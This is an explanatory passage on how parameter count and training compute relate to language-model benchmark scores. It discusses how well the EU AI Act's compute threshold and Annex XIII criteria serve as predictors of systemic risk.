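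Even an estimate of the best attainable scores can be far too low when models reason at greater length. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations could reach 54% on the hardest MATH problems. Qwen3-4B used slightly fewer, about 8.6 × 10²³, and scored 97.0% on MATH-500 in thinking mode, or about 15 errors in 500 problems. If a fifth of the problems were at the hardest level and all 15 errors were among them, the model would still have solved 85% of those. Zhang and colleagues tested models with a standard leaderboard procedure, so much of the difference may come from test conditions.

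Size predicts factual recall more accurately than mathematical reasoning. With 90% confidence, it predicts a model's score on Bojie Li's test of obscure facts to within about 8 points, compared with about 15 points for IMO-AnswerBench.

### Parameter count in the EU AI Act

The European Union uses size and compute as partial stand-ins for capability. The EU AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also place a model in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

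Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria for such decisions, starting with the number of parameters. Next are the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The parameter criterion gives no threshold and does not specify whether to count total or active parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters.

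The European Commission's guidance puts more emphasis on other criteria. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples, and notes that the Commission may update the compute threshold. In its answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The compute threshold does not predict reasoning scores well across models from different years. Epoch AI estimates that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was above the threshold. Qwen3-32B's pretraining was below it, yet Qwen3-32B scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond.

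Small models will almost never reach the threshold through their own pretraining. A 3B model would need about 560 trillion training tokens, more than 15 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. VibeThinker-3B's success in contests is not a measure of systemic risk, so it does not show that the rule overlooks a dangerous model.

The evidence supports using parameter count as one criterion among several, mainly as a clue to how much a model knows. Total parameters are the better measure for this. A small parameter count is not good evidence that a model lacks a particular reasoning ability, so a regulator concerned about such an ability would need to test for it directly, and again when better post-training becomes available.
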